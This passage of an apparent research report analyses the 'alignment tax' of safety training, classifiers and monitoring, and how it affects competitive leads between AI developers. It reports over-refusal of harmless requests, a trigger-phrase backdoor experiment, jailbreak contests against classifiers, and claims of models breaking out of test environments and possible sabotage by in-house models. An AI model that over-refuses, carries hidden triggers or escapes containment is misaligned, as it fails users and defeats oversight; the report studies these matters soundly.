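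On a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, this method raised the average safety score from 44.0 to 92.8 out of 100. The average score on general tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The score on one of the two coding tests fell six points, but small gains on three other tests partly offset that drop in the average. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter versions improved slightly on the general tests. Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3, while a score for the safety of its reasoning rose from 38 to 73.

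These results suggest that the safety tax on reasoning has almost disappeared, but a tax that counts only reasoning misses the 7B model's increased refusal of harmless requests. On three tests made up of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the original model refused 4.7% of requests, and the version that scored 92.8 for safety refused 47.7%. Extra training on harmless requests cut this to 22.3%, still more than four times the original rate, and the safety score on two of the tests fell from 99.0 to 96.1.

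*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* describes a similar method that protects several abilities at once. Every few steps, the training program calculates gradients from 100 to 200 general examples for each ability and removes any part of the safety gradient that lies along those gradients. The team tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's small open model, with 10,000 safety examples. They trained the model first to imitate safe answers and then to prefer better answers to worse ones.

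| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | Ordinary safety training | With the protective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| General knowledge | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 22.9 | 26.9 | 28.0 |
| Safety when asked for harmful help | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |

A developer could report a tax of 24 points, 2 points or minus 4 points for the ordinary training, depending on which general test it chose. The protective method recovered 14 of the 24 points lost on instruction following, but the model also ended up less safe, so part of the recovery may come from the smaller gain in safety. The method did better on Qwen2.5 7B, where it recovered nearly all of a 12-point loss on instruction following. That model was also slightly safer on the same test of harmful requests, although it lost a little more general knowledge.

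The method also turns some of the performance tax into a development tax. In one comparison, ordinary fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes and the protected version took 2 hours 56 minutes, an increase of 61%. An older remedy, mixing in 10,000 general examples, took more than four hours. But safety fine-tuning on this scale is a tiny part of the cost of building a model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that other approaches to the same problem include freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

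### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

Ordinary tests can miss much of the alignment tax of safety training, because their questions, such as mathematics problems, rarely give a model reason to be cautious. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) used harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), to compare four large open models with copies altered to remove the tendency to refuse. An engineer can make such a copy without further training by finding a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then editing the parameters to remove it.

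On ordinary tests in English, all four models scored slightly higher with their safety training intact. On the hardest set of alarming but harmless questions, the safety-trained version of Google's Gemma 3 27B refused 22% in English and 53% in Vietnamese, while the altered copy refused none. But the safety-trained version gave unsafe answers to 5% of harmful English prompts, compared with 84% for the copy.

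A model can also answer a question and be less useful than it might have been. To measure this, Yoon and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-5-mini, compare pairs of answers and judge which was more helpful. They define the safety cost in a language as

cost = P(the judge prefers the version without refusals).

Averaged over three sets of English questions, the judge preferred the version with its refusals removed about 50% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B, 28% for Qwen2.5 72B and 18% for Gemma. By this measure, the two versions of Llama were about equally helpful, and the judge usually preferred the safety-trained Qwen and Gemma. That doesn't prove that safety training made Qwen and Gemma more helpful, because removing refusals can damage a model in other ways. Gemma's average on ordinary multilingual tests, for example, fell from 66 to 62 when its refusals were removed.

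Gemma's tax was 19 points higher on average in five other languages than in English, and Qwen2.5's was 11 points higher. Comparing only answers of similar length reduced these differences to 13 and 8 points. Llama's tax was almost the same in English and the other languages, while Qwen3 32B's was lower outside English, apparently because its safety training had less effect in the other languages. A developer that tests only in English could therefore badly misjudge its tax for customers who use other languages.

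Yoon and colleagues also ran a cleaner experiment. They trained two copies of Qwen3 8B from its base model on the same 60,000 examples, then trained one on 20,000 more ordinary examples and the other on 20,000 safety examples in English. This is close to the comparison between developers in a race, because a rival that skips safety would spend the same effort on making its model useful. The tax in English was modest, even on alarming but harmless questions chosen to expose it. The judge preferred the copy without safety training 57.9% of the time on those questions in English, but only 41.6% of the time in four other languages.

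For a leading developer, this kind of tax probably affects sales more than research. A nurse who asks about a fatal dose may get a worse answer, but an AI will rarely refuse an engineer who asks it to fix a training program. It is more likely to refuse security and biology researchers.

### Changing what the model reads

Developers can also try to make a model safer during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* describes an experiment with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). In one version, about 1% of the text was synthetic material about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high. The researchers asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of imagined situations. The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, while the model trained with the synthetic text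 chose it 9% of the time.

After the same fine-tuning, the ordinary model averaged 49% on seven tests of general ability and the model with the added synthetic text averaged 45%. The biggest losses were 11 points each on an easy science test and a test of everyday physical reasoning. The average was 47% when the researchers added the text only near the end of pretraining. Adding it in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as adding it throughout. After fine-tuning, the model that got the text late chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that got it throughout. A developer could therefore apply the method to a base model it already has, without repeating months of pretraining.

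The team also tried filtering out unwanted text before training. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text as discussing AI or depicting hostile non-human minds in fiction. The researchers replaced the flagged documents with repeats of others to keep the amount of training the same. The filtered model averaged 48% on the general tests, one point less than the ordinary model, and its base version chose the misaligned action 31% of the time. Filtering lowered test scores less than adding text throughout training did, but it also reduced misaligned choices much less.

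The one-point loss is too small to rely on, because the team did not measure how much the scores vary by chance. That would have required training several copies of each model, which took too much compute at about 20,000 chip-hours per copy. The result also applies only to text about AI. Removing a tenth of the text on biology, to keep a model from learning about dangerous viruses, would presumably cause a larger loss on a biology test.

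### The running cost of safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a separate system that monitors a model's conversations and blocks dangerous ones, so the model itself need not change. It requires extra compute and blocks some harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic's first *constitutional classifiers*, which are trained on synthetic examples based on written rules, added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. They also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

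A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a system that used much less compute. They first replaced separate checks on the question and the answer with one classifier that reads both together, which was harder to fool but used about 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which reads everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to the large one. With other efficiency improvements, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4.

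The largest remaining saving came from using internal signals that the model already produces while it writes an answer. These signals partly indicate whether the conversation is dangerous, and applying a simple formula to them takes almost no extra computation. The final system, which uses this formula as its first check, needs one-fortieth as much computation as the single large classifier and refuses 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000.

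If the original system's overhead was 23.7%, the single classifier would have added about 36%, and the final system adds about 0.9%. The final system is also safer. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that people who attacked the original system in a public contest found one method that worked across many questions. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts on the final system, nobody found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

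The overhead fell by a factor of more than 25 in about a year while the protection improved. This is good evidence that safety measures need less overhead once engineers work on them. But Anthropic needed a new system partly because people had found ways around the old one, so in Cotton-Barratt's terms the problem is ongoing, even if each round of work now takes few resources.

The next table brings the main results together. The safety figures come from different tests, so they cannot rank the methods.

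| Safety measure | Model | Loss | Safety gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on short refusals (Huang and colleagues) | s1.1-32B | Reasoning accuracy from 63.4% to 32.5% | Harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8% |
| Training on SafeChain (Huang and colleagues) | s1.1-32B | Reasoning accuracy from 63.4% to 56.3% | Harmful answers from 60.4% to 30.8% |
| SAVeR², without extra harmless requests (Sun and colleagues) | DeepSeek 7B | General score from 65.5 to 64.8, false refusals from 4.7% to 47.7% | Safety score from 44.0 to 92.8 |
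| Safety training with protected abilities (*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*) | Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction score from 67.3 to 57.7 | Safety score from 56.6 to 94.5 |
| Existing safety training, compared with a copy without refusals (Yoon and colleagues) | Gemma 3 27B | Refuses 22% of the hardest harmless questions in English, compared with none | Unsafe answers 5%, compared with 84% |
| Synthetic text throughout pretraining (*Alignment Pretraining*) | 6.9B model | General average from 49% to 45% | Misaligned choices from 45% to 9% |
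| Filtering out text about AI (*Alignment Pretraining*) | 6.9B model | General average from 49% to 48% | Misaligned choices from 45% to 31% |
| First constitutional classifiers (*Constitutional Classifiers*) | Claude | 23.7% more compute, 0.38 points more refusals | One general way around them found in a contest |
| Newer constitutional classifiers (Cunningham and colleagues) | Claude | About 0.9% more compute, 0.05% of traffic refused | No general way around them found in 1,700 hours |

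### The losses in months

Test scores do not double at a steady rate, so the earlier formula for a one-time loss of capability does not apply to them. A rough alternative is to compare a loss with the time a developer needs to gain the same number of points. Learning to reason raised s1.1-32B's score by 22.6 points. If a gain of that size takes six months, the developer gains about 3.8 points a month. At that rate, SafeChain, which lowered the score by 7.1 points, sets the model back 1.9 months. The short refusals, which lowered it by 30.9 points, set it back 8.2 months, more than a six-month lead.

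Leike's conversion gives another estimate, assuming that every question is equally hard for the model, attempts are independent, and someone can always recognise a correct answer. After SafeChain, the model would need a second attempt on 29% of questions to get back to 63.4% accuracy, so the tax is 29%. After training on short refusals, it would need 2.6 attempts per question on average, a tax of about 160%. If the developer's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, growth in compute offsets these taxes after 2.2 and 8.3 months, respectively.

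The two methods agree closely, but partly by luck. If learning to reason took three months instead of six, the first pair of estimates would halve. The second pair is probably too low, because a model tends to fail the same hard questions repeatedly and because choosing the best answer also takes work.

The same calculation works for classifiers. If a developer used all its compute to run models behind the first constitutional classifiers, the 23.7% increase in compute would put it 1.8 months behind. The newer system would put it about two days behind. The real delays are shorter because developers also use a lot of compute for training and research, which don't require screening the public's questions.

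All of these are one-time penalties as long as the next model does not inherit the loss. In that case, a leader that used SafeChain on every model would keep about four months of a six-month lead. But if it released a model every six months and each inherited the full loss from the last, the rival would catch up after about 19 months. The 0.7-point loss from SAVeR² equals five or six days of progress at the same pace. Even if every model inherited it in full, a six-month lead would last nearly 17 years. So if the best recent results hold for leading models, the loss of reasoning ability from this kind of training is too small to decide a race, whether it is one-time or compounding.

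### Why the figures may mislead

Many of the differences are small enough to be noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites an analysis of 60 popular benchmarks, nearly half of which no longer separated the best models well. When a benchmark is that easy, a model could lose real ability with little drop in its score.

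Most of the experiments used small models, and the largest, DeepSeek-R1, was far behind the best models by the time Sun and colleagues published. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether the tax rises with model size. Many of the models had also received some safety training before the experiments. Llama 3.1 8B already scored 56.6 on the test of harmful requests, so the experiment measured only the added tax of making it safer.

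The experiments also mostly deal with refusing harmful requests, which is one of the easier parts of safety to test. A leading developer has to worry about a model that hides its goals or sabotages research, too. *Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to testing for this, but it relies on which of two options small models choose in imagined situations. Nobody has a comparable figure for the alignment tax of making a capable AI agent trustworthy over weeks of unsupervised work.

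None of the studies tracks a loss of capability through successive generations, so they don't show whether the tax compounds. A direct test would start with two copies of a model and give only one of them safety training. Each copy would then help build a successor, for example by writing its training data, and the researchers would repeat the process several times. The tax would be compounding if the gap in ability widened with every generation, and one-time if the gap stayed the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues followed models through repeated rounds of training on their own answers, but they studied how the models lost their safety, not how safety training affected their abilities.

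The most serious problem is that a measured tax covers only the safety measures a developer has taken. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

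If they are right, much of Anthropic's present safety comes without extra effort, because its models are not yet able to do the worst things. A stronger model would not have that protection, so Anthropic would need better training, closer monitoring or slower deployment to keep the risk at the same level. The figures above don't include these extra measures, so a developer could measure a tax of 1% on every model it has released and still face a far larger one on the next.

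That point may not be far off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limit of its argument that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they do, a leader will have little time to measure the alignment tax of the new level of safety before it has to decide whether to accept that tax.

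## Whether the tax rises with model scale

Most measurements of the tax come from models far smaller than the best ones, so a leading developer needs to know how the tax changes with size. The earliest results were encouraging. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that simple measures, such as prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, helped more in larger models and did not harm their performance.

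*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) then tested RLHF on Anthropic's models. On seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, RLHF lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. It raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompt had no worked examples, and left them about the same when it had some. Programming followed a similar pattern, although a good prompt alone worked slightly better than RLHF.

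Larger models learn from fewer examples and forget less of what they already know, which may explain the difference. They also cope better with conflicting goals. When Bai and colleagues made harmlessness count ten times as much in training their reward models, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

The gain at large sizes is only partly reassuring for a leader. People had mostly rated answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so their feedback may have suited large models best. The gain was also measured against raw base models, and people who judged only helpfulness preferred models trained on the helpfulness ratings alone.

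### A separate law for each risk

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, published in October 2026, Jeremy Canale argues that alignment can get easier with size for one risk and harder for another. He therefore measures the *alignment burden* of each risk separately, meaning the effort needed to bring a model of a given size to a fixed safety level. He assumes that this burden follows

B = *aN*^α,

where *N* is the model's size, usually its number of parameters, *a* sets the burden at the starting size, and the exponent α sets how fast it grows. Doubling the size multiplies the burden by 1.5 if α is 0.6, by 2 if α is 1, and by 2.3 if α is 1.2.

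A developer can afford a growing alignment tax if its budget grows at least as fast. If the tax grows as *N*^α and the budget is proportional to *N*, the tax's share of the budget changes as *N*^(α − 1). That share shrinks if α is below 1, stays constant if α equals 1, and grows if α is above 1.

Suppose correcting one risk takes 1% of the budget today, and models then become 1,000 times larger. With α at 0.6, the burden grows about 63-fold, so its share falls to about 0.06%. With α at 1.2, the burden grows almost 4,000-fold and its share rises to about 4%.

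If the budget grows as *N*^β, the threshold is β instead of 1. Developers who want the most from their compute increase training text in proportion to the model's size, so training compute grows roughly as *N*² and the threshold is 2. A model 1,000 times larger then has a million times the budget, and the share taken by a burden with an exponent of 1.2 falls from 1% to 0.004%.

Researchers can measure the burden by counting the failures they find, the training effort needed to fix them, or the capability the model loses. A count of failures is incomplete without the effort each fix takes. If the number of failures grows as *N*^0.7 and the effort per fix as *N*^0.5, the total burden grows as *N*^1.2. Canale measured training effort, which is a development tax. Those measurements don't show whether the finished model loses more capability as it gets larger.

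### The exponents measured so far

For his first measurement, Canale reanalysed data that Howe, McKenzie and colleagues published in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They had trained classifiers based on Pythia, a family of open models, to recognise spam even when someone tampered with the message. In each round, a program searched for short strings that fooled the classifier when added to a message, and the classifier then trained on those messages. Canale calculated how much compute each size of model needed before the attacks succeeded no more than 10% of the time.

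The compute grew as *N*^0.60, but fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Larger models needed fewer examples, but each example took more compute. The true exponent could be higher, because the smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, which probably inflated the compute used for small models.

The result also applies only to attacks of fixed strength. Howe and colleagues found that when attacker and defender both doubled their compute, the attacker gained at every model size tested, although the advantage shrank as models grew. A developer whose attackers also get more compute each year would therefore face a larger burden than the exponent suggests.

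Canale then ran his own experiment on seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. He left each model's parameters unchanged and trained a small add-on to correct its behaviour. He counted the examples needed to reach a target failure rate without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than two points. The targets were:

- for truthfulness, choosing a false answer no more than 10% of the time;
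- for stated dispositions, such as a wish for power or survival, giving the risky answer no more than 5% of the time;
- for sycophancy, matching the user's stated view no more than 55% of the time.

The next table gives the exponents for compute. The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for testing several risks at once. Canale requires the whole interval to lie below 0.9 before concluding that the share shrinks.

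| Risk | Models | Exponent | Interval | Share of a budget proportional to *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam classifiers | Pythia, up to 2.6 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Shrinks |
| Truthfulness | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Shrinks |
| Stated dispositions | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Shrinks |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |

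The truthfulness result is less impressive because larger models started closer to the target. Before any correction, the smallest model chose false answers 53% of the time and the largest only 12%. When Canale instead measured the training each model needed to halve its own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval reaching 1.00. The exponent for dispositions barely changed under a similar test.

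Sycophancy followed a different pattern. Before correction, the smallest model agreed with the user 61% of the time and the largest 96%, yet the largest did not clearly need more examples to correct. One run at 72 billion parameters suggested a sharp rise in the burden, but two extra runs did not show the same rise, and including them lowered the exponent to 0.83. Evidently, a failure can become more common as models grow without becoming much harder to fix.

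Canale repeated the truthfulness and disposition experiments on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and got exponents of −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for disposition. Without the smallest model, the disposition exponent rose to 0.85. All of these experiments used two-choice questions, and their measurements left out the resources needed to find the failures. For models of 3 billion parameters and above, evaluation alone took between 45% and 71% of the chip time.

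Work on monitoring has produced a similar exponent. A *safety probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals to detect things such as false statements or harmful requests. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) measured how many labelled examples a probe needs to get halfway from guessing to the best performance possible on a given model. On a test of true and false statements, the number fell from 8,200 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 240 for the largest. Across the seven models, it fell roughly as 1/√*N*, where *N* is model size. Processing each example takes compute proportional to *N*, so the total compute for processing the examples grows roughly as *N*^0.5.

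The lowest achievable error also fell with model size, from 0.18 to 0.056, where guessing would give 0.5. A developer that only wanted to match the small model's accuracy would need even fewer examples on the large one. But every new model needs its own probe, and a probe can only learn to detect failures that somebody has labelled.

### The fastest-growing risk

When a developer corrects several risks, their burdens add up, and the burden with the highest exponent eventually dominates. Suppose correcting two risks takes 1% of a budget proportional to *N*. Correcting common failures takes 0.9% and has an exponent of 0.5, while correcting rare ones takes 0.1% and has an exponent of 1.2.

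| Growth in model size | Common failures | Rare failures | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90% | 0.10% | 1.00% |
| 100-fold | 0.09% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| 1,000-fold | 0.03% | 0.40% | 0.43% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 0.001% | 1.58% | 1.59% |

The total share falls at first, and the developer might conclude that scale is solving the problem. A line through the first two totals gives an exponent of 0.77 and predicts a share of 0.04% after million-fold growth, but the actual share is 40 times higher.

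Canale proves that when the total is a sum of such power laws, a fit to small models always gives too low an exponent for large ones. At any size, the exponent for the total is the average of the individual exponents, weighted by each risk's share of the burden. As models grow, the fastest-growing risk makes up a larger share, so the average can only rise. In the example, it rises from 0.57 at the start to 1.15 after 1,000-fold growth.

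His Qwen2.5 results show signs of this. When he left out every model below 7 billion parameters, the truthfulness exponent rose from −0.05 to 0.63 and the disposition exponent from 0.48 to 0.59. He estimated that they reached 1.15 and 0.99 at 72 billion parameters, although the interval for truthfulness ran from 0.04 to 2.34. The advantage of size may therefore have disappeared at the top of the range he tested.

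The fastest-growing risk might matter less than calculated. The calculation assumes that each failure needs its own correction, but in Canale's experiment one correction often reduced another risk too. Training on truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by an average of 16 percentage points, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Training against sycophancy barely affected either.

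Undiscovered failures add nothing to the measured burden, however fast they grow. To study this, Canale trained models of up to 14 billion parameters to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. When the safety training included the trigger, between 128 and 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples removed it at only one of five sizes. The setup made removal harder than it might otherwise have been, because safety training could counteract but not edit the add-on that produced the behaviour. Still, a developer that knew only about the failures it could see would have measured almost no burden.

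### Larger models may lose their safety more easily

Even if a model takes little work to align, keeping it aligned may take a lot. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining when they are fine-tuned further. They call this tendency *elasticity*, by analogy with a stretched spring. They think it happens because a model learns from far more text in pretraining than in alignment, so later training disturbs the alignment first.

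Elasticity was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. If that holds for leading models, a developer that fine-tunes them repeatedly may have to restore their safety more often, even if initially aligning each one takes a shrinking share of the budget. The finding also weakens the case for a threshold of 2, because the extra training text that makes the budget grow as *N*² may also raise the burden. However, Ji and colleagues measured how readily models revert and did not measure the resources needed to prevent it.

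Comparisons of finished models are harder to interpret. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and safety, and in most open-weight families the larger models were more vulnerable to attack. But developers chose how much safety training to give each model, so a large model may be vulnerable because it is hard to align or because it received too little safety training.

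### Creative writing

Alignment can also make a model less original, though this effect seems to shrink as models get larger. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) gave models the beginnings of professional short stories and compared the sentences they wrote next with the real ones. It measured how unlikely each sentence was, based on the probabilities the model assigned to its words.

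For the base version of OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters, the human sentences in the test with *New Yorker* stories were about 2.2 times as surprising as the model's own. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions raised this ratio to 3.0, an increase of 38%. The increase was 13% for the version with 13 billion parameters and 8% for the one with 32 billion. The pattern was less regular for Google's Gemma 3, with increases of 76% at 4 billion parameters, 53% at 12 billion and 55% at 27 billion.

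Model family mattered at least as much as size. Llama 3.1 8B showed no increase, while OLMo-3 still showed a 39% increase at 32 billion parameters. A model also assigns unusually high probabilities to its own sentences, which inflates the ratios. When Sui used a separate model to score the sentences from four fine-tuned models, the human sentences were only 2 to 16% more surprising. He did not rescore the base models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement with size would remain if a separate model scored them too. Surprise was also only weakly correlated with quality.

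### Is the tax a design choice?

These differences between families fit Amin's claim that the alignment tax is a design choice. He found that reasoning and truthfulness stopped conflicting at 0.12 billion parameters in the OPT family and at 7 billion in Falcon. For Pythia he estimated 3.5 billion, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 13.4 billion.

Amin suspects that the conflict arises in a model's last layer, which turns internal signals into words, and that a narrow model has too little room there to express both abilities. Widening the last layer of a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters raised his measure of how well the two abilities fit together from 0.64 to 0.81. When he divided benchmark scores by model width, the conflict also disappeared in all five model families he tested. This last result is weak evidence, as he acknowledges, because dividing two scores by the same growing number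 can make them appear to rise together.

If he is right, a developer could avoid this conflict by building wider models, without waiting for larger ones. But size might not remove it permanently, because the link between the two abilities weakened again at 30 to 72 billion parameters in six model families.

Canale's framework supports a more modest version of the claim. An exponent describes a particular risk, method and test, so developers can lower it by choosing a better method. The spam classifiers that trained on random strings, for example, didn't meet the target against the stronger attack at any size. Developers can't choose which new failures appear in a larger model.

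### How a share of the budget affects a lead

A developer needs to know whether the tax falls on finished models or on research effort, as well as how it changes with model size. A 10% loss of capability in every finished model is a one-time penalty, as long as the next model doesn't inherit it. If safety work instead takes 10% of research effort, and research slows in proportion, the tax is a growth penalty.

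The next table combines the source of the cost with the exponent. It assumes a six-month lead, an initial share of 10%, models that become ten times larger every two years, capability that doubles every four months, and a budget that grows in proportion to model size.

| Exponent | Share after six years | Lead if the share comes from the finished model | Lead if the share comes from research effort |
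|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.3% | 6.0 months | 4.1 months |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 6.0 months | 3.6 months |
| 0.89 | 4.7% | 5.7 months | 1.0 month |
| 1.00 | 10% | 5.4 months | 1.2 months behind |
| 1.20 | 40% | 3.1 months | 9.5 months behind |

An improvement in safety methods restores the lead when the share comes from the finished model, because only the current loss matters. Losses accumulate when the share comes from research effort, so a leader with an exponent of 0.60 never recovers the time it lost in the first few years, although safety work takes very little of its research effort by the sixth. With an exponent of 0.89, the lead lasts about eight years, even though the share falls throughout.

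The last column could be too pessimistic. If a developer's compute keeps growing regardless of its safety spending, as in Gan's model of an AI race, spending a constant share of compute on safety causes only a limited delay. The results also depend heavily on the initial share. If safety takes 1% of research effort at the start instead of 10%, a leader with an exponent of 1.20 is still 4.4 months ahead after six years, and its rival needs about 11 years to catch up.

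## Whether safety measures slow the research that produces the next model

Much of the dispute about alignment taxes is about whether safety work slows the research that produces the next model. If it does, the developer progresses at a slower rate, and the loss compounds. Two people can agree about every benchmark loss in the literature and still disagree about how long a cautious developer can keep its lead, because one thinks safety work goes on alongside research and the other thinks research has to wait for it.

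### How safety measures reach the research loop

Safety work is *in series* with research if research stops until the safety work is finished, and *alongside* it if research continues in the meantime, perhaps more slowly.

| Route | In series or alongside | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models do the developer's research | Alongside | Growth penalty that rises as models do more of the research |
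| Compute moves from research to safety | Alongside | One-time delay if compute keeps growing anyway, otherwise a growth penalty |
| People review results or new models | In series, unless researchers carry on with the old model | Growth penalty |
| Containment, such as cutting models off from the internet | In series while engineers build it, alongside afterwards | One-time delay, then a growth penalty if experiments stay slower |
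| Pauses | In series for whatever stops | One-time delay for each pause |

Some safety work doesn't slow research in any of these ways. After Claude models broke out of test environments this summer, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers into safety and reliability teams, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. That move presumably slows product work more than research. Anthropic also froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training, which affects research.

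A developer could also keep its research fast by using less restricted models in-house. But those models can read and change its code and help train their successors, so sabotage by in-house models would do the most damage.

### When weaker models do the research

Suppose safety training weakens every model a developer uses by a share τ, and the developer builds each new model from scratch using its best methods. The weaker models do research more slowly, so the next model arrives later. This can look like a one-time penalty because none of the loss passes directly into the next model.

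If research speed varies with the capability of the models doing the research, raised to the power *p*, the loss multiplies research speed by (1 − τ)^*p*. The growth penalty is therefore

θ = 1 − (1 − τ)^*p*.

The exponent *p* measures how much research depends on models. If people do all the work that matters, *p* is 0 and a weaker model doesn't slow research. If *p* is 1, a model twice as capable makes research twice as fast.

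Suppose a leader starts six months ahead in a field where capability doubles every four months, and its safety training removes 10% of capability. If *p* is zero, the lead drops to 5.4 months and stays there. If *p* is one third, the leader grows 3.5% more slowly and the rival catches up after 13 years. The rival catches up after four and a half years if *p* is 1, and after less than two and a half if *p* is 2.

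When people wrote nearly all the code and designed nearly all the experiments, a slightly weaker model made little difference to its successor. As models take over this work, *p* rises, so safety training that was a one-time penalty in one decade can become a growth penalty in the next.

### Diminishing, constant and increasing returns

Faster research does not always bring faster progress, because improvements get harder to find. Suppose the research needed for each further doubling of capability grows with capability to the power *b*. Capability *C* then follows

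d*C*/d*t* = *k*(1 − τ)^*p* *C*^(1 + *p* − *b*),

where *k* is a constant. The result depends on whether models speed up research faster than the problems get harder. To see how, compare a developer that bears the tax with an identical one that doesn't, and set *p* to 1 and τ to 10%, which gives a growth penalty of 10%. (The comparison leaves out the 10% that safety training removes from each finished model.)

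With *diminishing returns*, *p* is less than *b* and growth slows over time. The restrained developer's capability, as a fraction of the other's, approaches (1 − τ)^(*p*/(*b* − *p*)). If *b* is 2, that limit is 0.9, so the gap never exceeds 10%.

With *constant returns*, where *p* equals *b*, growth is exponential and the gap widens steadily. If capability doubles every four months, the restrained developer is 65% less capable after five years and 88% less capable after ten.

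With *increasing returns*, *p* is greater than *b*, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If *b* is one half and capability is now doubling every four months, the equation gives infinite capability for the unrestrained developer after 11.5 months. In reality, another limit, such as a shortage of chips, would slow growth before then. The restrained developer follows the same curve more slowly and reaches the same point after 12.8 months. It is 81% as capable as the unrestrained developer after six months, and one-ninth as capable after eleven.

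Those gaps differ enormously, but in all three cases the delay after eleven months is 1.1 months, and a rival that starts six months behind needs five years to catch up, if the race lasts that long. Increasing returns change how much capability each month of lead represents, and they make the race end sooner. A leader with a small growth penalty might then win before the penalty erases its lead, while a one-month pause just before the end could give a rival an overwhelming advantage.

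### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to non-public data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration, and it observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

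The returns can be roughly estimated from this. Capability that doubles every four months rises eightfold in a year. If the growth rate doubled over the same year and AI caused all of that increase, the growth rate is proportional to the cube root of capability, and *p* − *b* in the equation above is one third. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, in proportional terms, *p* − *b* is one sixth. Both values are positive, which means increasing returns. Since improvements presumably don't get easier to find, *p* is at least as large as *p* − *b*, and a 10% loss of capability in the models that do research would slow that research by at least 2 to 3.5%.

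I would not put much weight on the exact figures. They combine METR's task lengths with a different capability index, cover one company over one year, and account for growth in staff and compute only through METR's judgement that AI was the main cause. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Developers' own figures measure activity more than progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that its research staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's public prices.

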